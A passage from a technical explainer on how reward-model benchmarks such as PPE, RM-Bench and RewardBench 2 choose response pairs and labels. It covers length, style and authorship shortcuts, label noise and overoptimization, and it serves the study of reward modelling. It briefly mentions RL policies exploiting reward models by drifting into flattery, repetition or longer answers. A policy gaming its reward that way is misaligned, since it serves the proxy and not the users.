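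They then had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step, leaving the rejected solutions unchanged. Next, they also replaced the rejected solutions with wrong answers from a random mix of models. The table shows accuracy for four of their 14 reward models. The last column shows how often each one picked a correct solution from a small math model's 64 attempts at each problem.

| Reward model | Human solution against GPT-4 | Rewritten solution against GPT-4 | Rewritten solution against mixed models | Correct picks from 64 attempts |
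|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant 1.4B | 95.1% | 20.2% | 50.6% | 26.2% |
| GRM-Gemma 2B | 66.9% | 98.4% | 42.8% | 29.6% |
| Skywork 8B | 97.8% | 98.1% | 68.9% | 39.4% |
| InternLM2 7B | 94.9% | 79.3% | 75.1% | 46.0% |

The OpenAssistant model scored very well on the original pairs but far below chance when GPT-4o lengthened the correct solutions, apparently because it gave shorter answers higher scores. On the mixed pairs it did no better than guessing, which fits its poor performance at picking solutions.

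The same research group had found the problem a year earlier in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RewardMATH, a benchmark of 483 problems. Each problem has one correct solution, which GPT-4 rewrote from a human solution, and nine wrong solutions by various models. A reward model gets the point only if it scores the correct solution above all nine wrong ones. According to the paper's project page, the OpenAssistant model ranked near the top on RewardBench but scored lower on RewardMATH than the model that came last on RewardBench.

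*AceMath* (2024), a report on training math models, contrasts accuracies above 95% on RewardBench's math pairs with about 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH. Some of that drop comes from the format, because a guess is right half the time on a pair but only a tenth of the time among ten solutions. If a reward model beat each wrong solution independently with probability *p*, it would beat all nine with probability *p*⁹, and a score of 30% would imply a *p* of about 87%. Errors on the same problem tend to be correlated, so the true *p* is probably lower, but it could still be well above 30%. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) pairs the correct solution with one of the nine wrong ones at random, which restores the 50% baseline.

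### Testing for shortcuts with a length baseline

A builder can check for a length shortcut without running a reward model by always picking the response with more tokens and computing how often that choice matches the label. If length carries no information about the label, the accuracy should be close to 50%. For *n* independent pairs, the standard error is 50/√*n* percentage points, or 2.2 points for 500 pairs.

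Frick and colleagues included such a baseline in PPE, called NaiveVerbosityModel. The table compares it with the best conventional reward model on each part and leaves out language models that act as judges.

| Part of PPE | Length baseline | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | 59.8% | 66.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 48% | 77% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50% | 79% |
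| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 48% | 59% |
| MBPP-Plus (programming) | 31% | 74% |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 52% | 64% |

The length rule beats five of the 13 reward models on the human votes, including Nemotron-4-340B, by far the largest. A longer answer is sometimes more helpful, so this does not prove that the votes are bad. But a reward model that scores 60% on these pairs may only be rating longer answers higher.

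The 31% score on programming is more surprising. It means that a rule that picks the shorter program would be right about 69% of the time, which would beat all but one of the 15 reward models and judges in the paper's comparison. Frick and colleagues describe their correctness labels as naturally unbiased by style, but the baseline supports this only for mathematics, not for code. Builders should therefore worry about a baseline score far from 50% in either direction.

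The same test works for any feature that a program can count, such as bullet points, headings, solution steps or the phrase "I'm sorry". For authorship, the rule ranks the models that wrote the responses and always picks the response from the higher-ranked model.

If a baseline can pick the chosen response by length alone, the builder can discard pairs until the chosen and rejected responses match in length, or balance the set so that the chosen response is longer in half the pairs. Balancing returns the length baseline to 50% accuracy, but the responses within each pair still differ in length, so a reward model with a length bias still judges some pairs correctly and others incorrectly because of it. RM-Bench uses this effect to measure the bias.

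### How RM-Bench builds its pairs

Liu and colleagues generated almost all of RM-Bench's responses with GPT-4o, but the source of the error depends on the domain.

| Domain | Prompts | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o's answer | The same answer after a model was prompted to insert factual errors |
| Math | 529 | A correct GPT-4o sample | An incorrect GPT-4o sample |
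| Code | 228 | A GPT-4o sample that passes the unit tests | A GPT-4o sample that fails them |
| Safety, harmless request | 157 | GPT-4o's helpful answer | A refusal by GPT-4o under an overcautious system prompt |
| Safety, harmful request | 284 | GPT-4o's refusal | A harmful answer from an uncensored model |

Only the chat domain contains inserted errors. Its prompts come from AlpacaEval, from which the team removed 286 that did not depend on factual knowledge, such as "How are you feeling today?". Annotators then checked that each chosen answer was accurate and that each rejected one contained the inserted errors. In math and code, the errors are ones GPT-4o made without being told to. For harmful requests, one model wrote the chosen answers and another wrote the rejected ones, so authorship reveals the label in about a fifth of the benchmark.

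GPT-4o tends to write long answers with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists), so the team used that as the first of the three styles. They had GPT-4o remove the formatting to get a detailed plain-text version, then summarize that to get a concise one. In chat, the concise version averages 40 tokens and the formatted one more than 400. A summary that short can leave out the inserted error, so anyone who copies this method should check the labels again after restyling.

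Within each style, chosen and rejected answers are similar in length in math and code, but less so in chat, where detailed rejected answers average 406 tokens and detailed chosen ones 351. A reward model that scores longer answers higher is therefore at a slight disadvantage in chat even when both answers have the same style.

### The three-by-three grid

Comparing each of the three chosen versions with each of the three rejected versions gives nine comparisons per prompt. In an invented example, the prompt asks why the Moon has phases. The chosen response explains that people on Earth see different amounts of the Moon's sunlit half, while the rejected response blames Earth's shadow. Suppose a reward model gives the correct explanation 0.5 points more than the wrong one in the same style. It adds 1.2 points for detail and another 0.4 for Markdown. The numbers in parentheses are the resulting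 scores.

| | Rejected, concise (0.5) | Rejected, detailed (1.7) | Rejected, Markdown (2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, concise (1.0) | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Chosen, detailed (2.2) | Right | Right | Right |
| Chosen, Markdown (2.6) | Right | Right | Right |

Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal, where both responses have the same style. Here it is 3/3, or 100%. Easy accuracy covers the three cells below the diagonal, where the chosen response has the more elaborate style, and is also 100%. Hard accuracy covers the three cells above the diagonal, where the rejected response has the more elaborate style. The model gets only one of these right, for a hard accuracy of 33%. The average over all nine cells is 78%.

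This model scores the correct explanation higher when the styles match. It fails two hard comparisons because it adds 1.2 points for detail and only 0.5 for correctness, and it passes the third because Markdown adds only 0.4. A model that ignored content and always preferred the more elaborate style would score 100% on easy comparisons, 0% on hard ones and, by guessing, 50% on the diagonal, for an overall average of 50%. The difference between easy and hard accuracy therefore shows how strongly style affects a model's choices, and normal accuracy shows how well it detects errors when style is equal.

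### What reward models scored on RM-Bench

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024 and listed the top 20. The table shows six of these and the average of all 20.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| InternLM2 20B | 82.6% | 71.6% | 50.7% | 68.3% |
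| Eurus 7B | 87.2% | 70.2% | 40.2% | 65.9% |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Average of the top 20 | 83.1% | 69.8% | 46.0% | 66.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 46.6% as the average performance of the best models under style interference, but that number is the hard accuracy of one model, Skywork 8B. The claim still holds, since the top 20 models average 46.0% hard accuracy, and 13 of them score below the 50% expected from guessing.

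Models that score below chance can often still detect the errors, as their average normal accuracy of almost 70% shows, but a preference for elaborate answers outweighs what they detect. The problem is worst in math and code, where Skywork 8B's hard accuracy is 28.4% and 30.7%, respectively. Its overall score is higher partly because it gets 95.7% in safety, where the difference between refusing and complying is obvious.

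SOLAR, a chat model trained with DPO, does better on hard comparisons than on easy ones, which suggests the opposite bias, a preference for plainer answers. High accuracy on hard comparisons is therefore not enough to show that a reward model ignores style, so readers also need to see its accuracy on easy ones.

Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, which should in principle solve the problem. Liu and colleagues plotted these scores and found that the correctness score clearly separated chosen from rejected responses only in safety. In math and code, the two groups largely overlapped. They also found that DPO models scored 2.0 to 5.3 points higher than conventional reward models trained on the same four preference datasets.

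### Natural errors and how PPE filters them

Frick and colleagues object to the common practice of producing rejected responses by altering the chosen one or changing the prompt to force a mistake. They argue that this biases what errors look like and when they occur. During RLHF, a reward model scores a policy's unforced mistakes, which may look quite different.

In the correctness part of PPE, the incorrect responses are mistakes that models made on their own. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each answered up to 500 prompts from each of five tests, 32 times per prompt. All 32 responses to a prompt come from the same model, so a reward model can't identify the correct ones by recognizing which model wrote them. PPE measures accuracy on five pairs drawn from each set of 32, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

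They kept a prompt only if between 10% and 90% of its 32 responses were correct (4 to 28 responses), with exceptions for tests that had few usable prompts. The upper limit removes prompts that are too easy, and the lower limit is meant to remove prompts where the model reached the right answer by luck, with nonsensical reasoning. A "correct" response to such a prompt may be no better than an incorrect one.

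This filter works less well when questions have few answer options. GPQA questions have four, so a model that guesses gets 8 of 32 responses right on average, and the prompt passes the lower limit about 97% of the time. Lucky guesses may be one reason every reward model and judge in the paper's comparison scores between 53% and 63% on GPQA, although the questions are also very hard.

The filter measures difficulty for the model that wrote the answers, not for the reward model. That model might fail half the time on a problem whose wrong answers are easy to spot. A builder who wants pairs that are hard for reward models also has to check how reward models score them. Preferably, the models used for this check won't appear in the final comparison, because selecting pairs that a model gets wrong unfairly lowers its score.

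### Choosing between natural and inserted errors

The main advantage of inserting errors is control over how the two responses differ. In RM-Bench's Schrödinger's cat pair, only one word differs, so a wrong ranking can only be due to that word. Two natural samples may differ in length, method, tone and several facts at once. In PPE's programming pairs, where the errors are natural, length is a strong cue to which response is correct.

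Inserting errors also works where natural errors are scarce or hard to find. Liu and colleagues started with 984 programming prompts and ended up with 228 for which GPT-4o produced both a correct and an incorrect program. This shortage gets worse as models improve. For open-ended factual questions, no program can search hundreds of samples for mistakes, but a builder who has asked for an error at least knows to look for one.

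The objection about realism is still serious, because a model told to make mistakes may make odd ones. One rejected answer about cricket in RewardBench 2 invents a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes, which looks like an error written on request. However, a rejected math answer in the same benchmark makes a mistake that a weak model could easily make on its own, calling a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80° obtuse because 80° is supposedly greater than 90°.

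PPE's human votes can help check whether RM-Bench's artificial style contrasts measure something real. Frick and colleagues report accuracy separately for votes in which the shorter response won, a natural counterpart to RM-Bench's hard accuracy. Six reward models appear both in that breakdown and in RM-Bench's top 20.

| Reward model | RM-Bench hard accuracy | PPE, shorter response won |
|---|---|---|
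| Nemotron-4-340B | 56.1% | 62.7% |
| InternLM2 20B | 50.7% | 52.4% |
| OffsetBias 8B | 50.2% | 54.0% |
| Skywork 8B | 46.6% | 54.7% |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.1% | 45.8% |
| Eurus 7B | 40.2% | 39.8% |

The correlation is about 0.94 across six models. That is too few models to be conclusive, but GPT-4o's restyled answers and real users' votes clearly show bias in mostly the same ones. The evidence for inserted factual errors is weaker, because they occur only in RM-Bench's chat domain, where some of the hard pairs also have wrong labels.

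It makes sense to use natural errors for the main score wherever a program can check the answers, and controlled edits to find out why a reward model fails.

### How RewardBench 2 mixes methods

Malik and colleagues chose a method for each domain of RewardBench 2. The table leaves out the handwritten Ties domain. The last column gives the range of scores for the paper's 21 leading models. Random guessing among the four responses would score 25%.

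| Domain | Source of the rejected responses | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Natural errors, plus answers written under a system prompt that asks for subtle mistakes | 67–87% |
| Precise Instruction Following | Natural failures to follow the added constraint | 35–66% |
| Math | Natural errors | 62–90% |
| Safety | Natural and prompted responses | 88–97% |
| Focus | Answers to slightly different questions | 81–98% |

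For Focus, a language model slightly rewrites the user's question, and the answer to the new question becomes a rejected response to the original. For example, one user asked about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The three rejected answers discuss its effects on international relations, the environment and American public opinion. They are fluent and may well be accurate, but they don't answer the question. This method, taken from LLMBar, keeps the writing quality of the chosen and rejected responses roughly equal.

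Most of the leading models score above 90% on Focus but do much worse on the natural failures in Precise Instruction Following. This is weak evidence that manufactured errors are easier to spot, because the two domains also test different skills. Comparing accuracy on manufactured and natural errors within Factuality, which contains both, would be a cleaner test of how much it matters how the errors are produced.

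The responses come from a pool of 20 models, plus some written by people. Malik and colleagues wanted variety, and a pool also limits the harm if a reward model favors text from the language model it started from. Suppose a reward model based on Llama gives Llama's responses a small bonus. If all the chosen responses came from Llama, the bonus would raise the reward model's accuracy across the whole benchmark. If the rejected responses came from Llama too, the bonus would cancel out. With 20 models supplying both chosen and rejected responses, the bonus affects only a few items and sometimes favors the rejected response.

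Some evidence suggests that the variety makes the items harder. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests whether reward models stay reliable when their inputs are perturbed, found more weaknesses with RewardBench 2's math items than with those in RM-Bench, where GPT-4o wrote all the responses. However, the two sets also use different problems.

### Sixteen designs compared

In 2025, Kim and colleagues published the most direct test of how to choose responses. They built 16 versions of a math benchmark from the same 500 problems, changing only the responses and the scoring, and ran 14 reward models on each version. They then checked which version best predicted overoptimization.

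To measure overoptimization, they had each reward model choose among up to 1,024 responses from a policy. As the number of responses grows, the choice moves further from the policy's ordinary output. Let *x* be that distance, *g*(*x*) the fitted curve for the reward model's own score and *f*(*x*) the curve for the true quality of its picks. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true one:

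$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where *k* is the largest distance tested. A value of 0 means that the reward model's score tracks real quality all the way. Computing γ takes over 500,000 model runs per reward model, so a benchmark that predicts it would save a great deal of work.

For nine of the designs, the table gives *r*², the share of the variation in γ between reward models that their benchmark scores explain. Each of the two columns is for a different policy, and both use the share of correct answers as the measure of true quality.

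| Chosen | Rejected | *r*², MetaMATH-Mistral 7B | *r*², Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution | GPT-4 without RLHF (as in RewardBench) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Human solution | One from a random model | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One from Gemma 2 27B | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One GPT-4o solution in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
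| GPT-4o rewrite | Three from random models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| One GPT-4o solution in three styles | One GPT-4o solution in three styles (as in RM-Bench) | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 0.89 | 0.71 |

Kim and colleagues first advise builders to make the two responses in a pair differ as little as possible except in correctness. Changing only one side of the RewardBench pairs helps little. For the first policy, rewriting only the human solutions raises *r*² from 0.03 to 0.18, and replacing only GPT-4's wrong solutions raises it to 0.25. Doing both raises it to 0.82, because the two sides resemble each other only when both are changed.

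Their second recommendation is to take responses from many models. With four different single models as the source of wrong solutions, *r*² ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 for the same policy, so relying on one source is risky. Two random draws from the whole pool both gave 0.82. They also recommend comparing several responses per prompt, but only if the responses differ in more than style. Three restyled copies of one wrong solution gave 0.21, compared with 0.92 for three solutions by different models.

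This advice and PPE's design, where one model writes all the responses to a prompt, both prevent authorship from revealing the label, though they seem to conflict. In the version with three responses on each side, the same 11 models wrote both the correct and the incorrect solutions, but in unequal shares. For example, GPT-4o wrote 12.8% of the correct ones and 5.7% of the incorrect ones. If the models on the two sides were chosen independently, the best rule for picking the correct solution by authorship alone would be right about 61% of the time. In RewardBench's math pairs, such a rule would be right every time. Drawing equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each model could bring the 61% closer to 50%.

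The low figure for the RM-Bench design calls for some caution because Kim and colleagues used their own reproduction. They describe its wrong solutions as artificially incorrect, while Liu and colleagues used natural errors in math. The mix of styles doesn't seem to explain the low figure, since using only same-style comparisons lowered *r*² further, to 0.34. RM-Bench's grid is also meant to measure style bias, which a single correlation with γ can't capture.

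With only 14 reward models, the difference between 0.82 and 0.92 could easily be chance, though the difference between 0.03 and 0.82 could not. The team also warns against maximizing *r*². One design correlated with γ at close to 0.9 but predicted the results of PPO training less well (0.74) than another design did (above 0.83). Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that the choice of responses affects how well accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance.

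Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. In a smaller test with nine reward models, Kim and colleagues drew three chosen and three rejected responses from several models for code and safety prompts. Scores on these responses predicted best-of-16 results better than scores on RewardBench or RM-Bench in both domains, although the safety result was unstable.

### When obvious pairs still belong

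Obvious pairs test whether a reward model works at all. A model that can't rank a sensible answer above gibberish has a basic fault, such as reversed training labels or inputs formatted differently from its training data. A few dozen obvious pairs will reveal this within minutes, before anyone runs a full evaluation.

Pairs that differ obviously also cover failures that can arise during RLHF. A policy can drift into repetition, empty flattery or answers in the wrong language if the reward model scores them highly. The reward model has to reject such answers reliably, but a benchmark made only of careful answers with one small error would not include them.

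Obvious pairs need the same protection against shortcuts as subtle ones. The OpenAssistant model scored 95.1% on RewardBench's math pairs, apparently by relying on length, so it would have passed a floor check based on them. A better check pairs a short correct answer with a long, well-formatted wrong one in half the cases and reverses the lengths in the other half.

The floor check on obvious pairs should be reported separately, as a pass or a fail, and left out of the main average. If half of a benchmark consists of obvious pairs on which every serious candidate scores 98%, a 10-point difference on the other half shrinks to 5 points overall.

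## Verifying which response is better

After collecting responses, a builder must determine which one deserves the label "chosen". A few automatic tests may be enough for a programming task, but people can disagree indefinitely about which advice or poem is better. Builders therefore use very different methods, and each produces different kinds of labeling errors.

### Unit tests and answer keys

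RM-Bench and the correctness part of PPE both label code by running it on a set of test inputs, and a program passes if it returns the expected outputs. For math and multiple-choice questions, a script extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored key. Neither method depends on anyone's taste, and both take little enough work that Frick and colleagues could label 81,760 responses.

Unit tests cover only some inputs. Suppose a prompt asks for a function that recognizes leap years, and the tests use 2023 and 2024. A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by four passes both tests, although it wrongly accepts 1900. Grading with an answer key usually goes wrong when the script doesn't recognize a correct answer in an unexpected form. Malik and colleagues ran into rounding differences, different units and long-form answers when they graded responses to real users' math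 questions.

A single mistake of this kind rarely reverses a label. If the faulty leap-year function passes and another function fails, both are wrong, but the chosen one may still be closer to correct. If the key contains "0.5" and the script rejects "1/2", both answers in the pair may be correct, which makes the label arbitrary.

A response can reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning. Frick and colleagues assume that experts always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. This assumption is reasonable for users who only need the result. But a student who wants to learn the method might prefer a clear derivation with a slip in the last line to a correct answer reached through two errors that cancel out.

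### Rule-checking programs and the spirit of a request

In RewardBench 2's Precise Instruction Following domain, a program checks whether each response satisfies the constraint added to the prompt. The program checks nothing else, so a response can pass and still be the worse answer.

In an invented example, the prompt is "Why do leaves change color in autumn? Answer in exactly three bullet points." A program counts the lines that start with a hyphen and passes a response if it has exactly three.

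| Response | Lines with a hyphen | Program | A careful reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: three points explaining that green chlorophyll breaks down and reveals yellow pigments | 3 | Pass | Good |
| B: "Leaves change", "It is autumn" and "Colors appear" as three points | 3 | Pass | Useless |
| C: the explanation from A, spread over four points | 4 | Fail | Accurate, but one point too many |
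| D: the explanation from A, with round bullets instead of hyphens | 0 | Fail | As good as A |

A and C make a fair pair because they explain the science equally well and differ only in whether they meet the constraint. If the builder pairs B with C, the program labels B as the chosen response, though most people would prefer C. A reward model that sensibly ranks C higher is then marked wrong. Pairing B with D produces a wrong label, because D follows the instruction and answers the question. The builder can fix the problem with D by having the program accept other bullet symbols, but no counting rule will detect that B is empty.

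Malik and colleagues consider it unclear whether a poor response that satisfies the constraint is better than a good one that misses it, so they tried to avoid such cases. They took all four responses to each prompt from the same model to keep their general quality similar, then checked by hand that following the constraint had not made the chosen response worse. The domain therefore mostly covers constraints that a model can follow with little loss of quality. It doesn't test how a reward model handles conflicts between a constraint and the quality of the answer, which are common in real use.

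### Majority votes among models

The math questions in RewardBench 2 come from users, so they have no answer key. Malik and colleagues sampled five responses from each of eight models and took the most common answer as the reference. They then used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to identify which responses matched the reference. For each question, they combined one matching response with three that did not match. They checked every item by hand because they had noticed mistakes in the matching.

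Voting works well when models make different mistakes, because no single wrong answer then gets many votes. It fails when many models make the same mistake. If 22 of the 40 responses give the same wrong answer to a misleading question and the other 18 are correct, the wrong answer becomes the reference and the correct responses become the rejected ones. Three of the eight models, which produce 15 of the 40 responses, belong to the Qwen family and may well make the same mistakes. The person who checks the item therefore has to solve the problem independently, because comparing the responses with the reference would not reveal that the reference is wrong.

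### Judgments by language models

For Factuality, GPT-4o labeled each response as accurate or inaccurate. The team then assembled sets of one accurate and three inaccurate responses, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate response in each set. The team discarded the sets on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total.

A simplified version with only two possible verdicts shows what such a filter can achieve. If each judge is wrong on a share *e* of the items, independently of the other, they disagree on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of them. The share of wrong labels among the items on which they agree is

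$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + (1-e)^2}$$

If two language-model judges make independent errors at the same rate, a disagreement rate of 30% implies that each is wrong on about 18% of pairs. Keeping only the pairs on which they agree then reduces the share of wrong labels to about 5%. But language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are probably not independent. When both judges make the same factual error, the wrong label stays in the benchmark. The filter also removes pairs that are difficult for two strong models, and these may be the pairs that would best separate good reward models.

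Claude's verdicts also seem to depend on how the team asked for them. Claude had agreed with the label on every item that survived the filter, but the same model picked the labeled response only 73.3% of the time when Malik and colleagues later tested it as a judge on Factuality. Unlike the later test, the filter asked only about accuracy. The later test may also have had Claude rate each response separately, which produces many ties. Even so, the gap suggests that agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems.

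For Safety, GPT-4o judged the responses with rubrics, which are written criteria for how to respond to each type of request. The team adapted the rubrics from CoCoNot, allowed partial refusals for some requests, and checked every item by hand. Rubrics make a judge more consistent, but the labels then depend on the policy in the rubrics. In one published item, a user asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The chosen response refuses and warns of infections and scarring, while the rejected ones give instructions. Another developer might prefer instructions with advice on hygiene. A reward model trained to that developer's policy would be marked wrong on this item even if it applied the policy correctly.

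RMB covers open-ended requests, for which no fixed rubric would work, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 write five key features that a good response to each request should have. GPT-4 then rated each response on a five-point scale by how well it matched them. The team paired responses with different ratings, but left out pairs with a gap of 2.5 points or more because they would be too easy.

To check these labels, Zhou and colleagues asked three people to compare 200 sampled pairs, without allowing ties. They agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. The corresponding figures for RewardBench's labels were 74.8% and 89.1%. People also disagree with one another, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of RMB's labels are wrong. But when people are split, a reward model still has to agree with GPT-4 to get the point. GPT-4o, which is closely related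 to the model that wrote the labels, has the highest overall score of the 19 models tested. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats it on helpfulness, so similarity to GPT-4 can't fully explain the results.

### Labels that are true by construction

In RewardBench 2's Focus domain, the rejected responses answer a slightly different question than the one in the prompt, so the builder knows which response is better without judging them. Malik and colleagues checked by hand that the method works but did not check every item.

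The method fails if the rewritten question means the same as the original. If the user asks "What should I feed a kitten?" and the rewrite is "What should I feed a young cat?", the rejected response is as good as the chosen one. The chosen response can also misread the original question, and the procedure would not detect this. Reading a random sample helps but leaves some doubt. If a builder reads 100 items and finds no wrong labels, the true rate of wrong labels could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

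### Crowd votes

The human-preference part of PPE takes its labels from the votes of Chatbot Arena users. Frick and colleagues sampled the votes so that each of the 20 models appeared about equally often. They chose models that had gone through RLHF because they expected those models' answers to be harder for reward models to tell apart. The 16,038 votes came from 6,120 people, an average of 2.6 each, so no individual's taste dominates. The prompts are in more than 121 languages, and slightly over half are in English.

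Crowd votes typically go wrong because people overlook factual errors. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, compares users' votes with the verdicts of experts who checked the answers with a search engine. Each of the 160 sampled comparisons was between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. Users agreed with the experts 72% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79.4% of the time for one of the weaker models and 89.8% for the other. The paper attributes most of the gap to users who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

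Frick and colleagues argue that a large number of votes reduces the noise in individual labels. More votes do make the average more precise, and with 16,038 votes, the standard error of a reward model's accuracy is only about 0.4 points. But more votes can't correct a careless one, because Arena users judge each prompt only once (*Similar Models, Broken Odds*, 2026) and PPE never combines several people's opinions of the same pair.

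### Why good judges match only about two-thirds of the votes

Frick and colleagues report their best result on the human votes, 68.6%, for a group of language models acting as judges. GPT-4o alone scored 67.7%, slightly above the best conventional reward model. Part of the shortfall from 100% is unavoidable when people disagree.

Let *q_i* be the share of users who would prefer the first response in pair *i*. The best possible judge always picks the response that most users prefer, and it matches a random user's vote with probability *q_i* or 1 − *q_i*, whichever is larger. The highest attainable accuracy is the average over all *n* pairs:

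$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(q_i,\, 1-q_i)$$

If users split 90 to 10 on half of the pairs and 60 to 40 on the other half, the highest accuracy a judge can expect is 75%. A judge that scored 68% on such a set would be much better than it seems, because it would be only 7 points below that ceiling.

With only one vote per pair, nobody can calculate PPE's ceiling directly. But the rate at which people agree with one another gives a range for it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen people make the same choice on a randomly chosen question. If this probability is *a*, and ties are not allowed, then

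$$a \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

To see why, let *d_i* = |2*q_i* − 1|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous one. The ceiling is (1 + the mean of *d*)/2, and agreement is (1 + the mean of *d*²)/2. The mean of *d* is at least the mean of *d*², because *d* is between 0 and 1, and at most the square root of the mean of *d*². In the example with the two kinds of splits, agreement is 67%, so the ceiling must be between 67% and 79%.

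For the Anthropic data from the first section, where annotators agree about 63% of the time, the formula gives a ceiling between 63% and 75%. The 79.4% agreement between the Arena experts would imply a ceiling between 79% and 88%. But those experts compared GPT-4-Turbo with clearly weaker models, while PPE compares strong models with one another. People probably agree less often on PPE's pairs, which would make its ceiling lower.

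Another result suggests that noise in single votes explains much of the shortfall. The group of judges that matched 68.6% of the votes ranked the 20 models almost exactly as the voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Its disagreements with individual voters seem to cancel out in the averages.

PPE scores have risen since 2024. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 69.4% for a reward model trained on a public set of Arena votes. Such training can teach a model the voters' habits. Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a collection of benchmark results, lists a more surprising 79.8% for one of the finished Skywork-Reward-V2 models. If that score reflects real skill, PPE's ceiling is close to 80% or higher, and the older judges made many avoidable errors. But the model could have memorized some of the votes. A builder could estimate the ceiling more precisely by asking two more people to judge a few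 hundred of the pairs.

### Correctness or preference

Frick and colleagues label PPE using ordinary users' votes and automatic checks. They avoid language models and expert annotators because both would bring their own preferences into the labels. Malik and colleagues object to all preference labels, whether from people or models, because preferences are subjective and a benchmark that uses them as labels turns them into a target for developers. They built RewardBench 2 around responses that are right or wrong instead.

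Neither benchmark is fully consistent with its creators' argument. RewardBench 2 relies on GPT-4o to label Factuality and Safety, and its Safety rubrics include policy choices. PPE's votes reflect the preferences of people who happen to use Chatbot Arena and the errors they miss.

The choice of label affects evaluation results. Malik and colleagues tested 17 of their own reward models on both parts of PPE and found a correlation of 0.93 between the human-preference and correctness scores. The correlation falls to about 0.63 when calculated from the published scores without the three models they deliberately made bad.

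Training results show more clearly that a reward model can learn to predict human votes without learning to detect errors. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the model trained on Arena votes beat one trained on a preference dataset for the OLMo 2 language model by 6.3 points on PPE's human votes, but lost to it by 13.0 points on RM-Bench and 14.5 on RewardBench 2. The two datasets differ in more than their labels, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

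When a response can be shown to be wrong, the label should reflect the error, because voters can't be expected to check every claim. People's preferences are the only evidence available when both responses are accurate and differ in tone or detail. A builder who needs both correctness and preference labels should report the scores separately, as PPE does. A later section covers which kind of label better predicts the quality of a trained policy.

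### Prompts with several equally good answers

Frick and colleagues leave out votes in which the user declared a tie. Every remaining pair therefore has a winner, but leaving out ties removes the cases that could show how a reward model treats equally good responses. A model might score one of two such responses five points higher for no good reason, and its accuracy would not change. RLHF would still train the policy to prefer that response.

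RewardBench 2 tests for this in its Ties domain. One prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers and countless incorrect ones. The score is a weighted combination of two conditions. First, every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one. Second, the gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the best and worst correct answers:

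$$\min(\text{correct}) - \max(\text{incorrect}) \;>\; \max(\text{correct}) - \min(\text{correct})$$

The table applies this rule to three invented reward models, with three of the correct colors and two incorrect ones.

| | Red | Green | Violet | Brown | Pink | Gap to incorrect answers | Gap among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
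| Model B | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Model C | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 2.0 |

Model A meets both conditions. Model B ranks every correct color above every incorrect one, so ordinary pairs would give it a perfect score, but it fails the second condition. A policy trained with Model B would gain 0.4 points by changing its answer from brown to violet and another 3.4 by changing from violet to red, so it would probably learn to answer "red" every time. Model C fails both conditions because it scores brown above violet. The rule compares gaps only within one model, so it works even if reward models use different scales.

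The method requires a complete list of correct answers, which limits it to simple questions. Nobody can list all the good poems about autumn.

### Labels that depend on the person or the request

For some prompts, the best answer depends on who is asking. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs for such cases. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that includes each user's earlier questions and a rubric of points the user wants covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote each chosen response using the rubric and each rejected response with instructions to avoid the rubric's points. Five annotators split the responses among themselves and rated them from 1 to 5, and the team regenerated those with problems.

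The chosen responses averaged 4.84 to 4.93 on the personal rubrics, depending on the topic, and the rejected ones averaged 1.44 to 1.49. The rejected responses also scored 0.27 to 0.67 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so the responses differ mainly, but not only, in personal fit.

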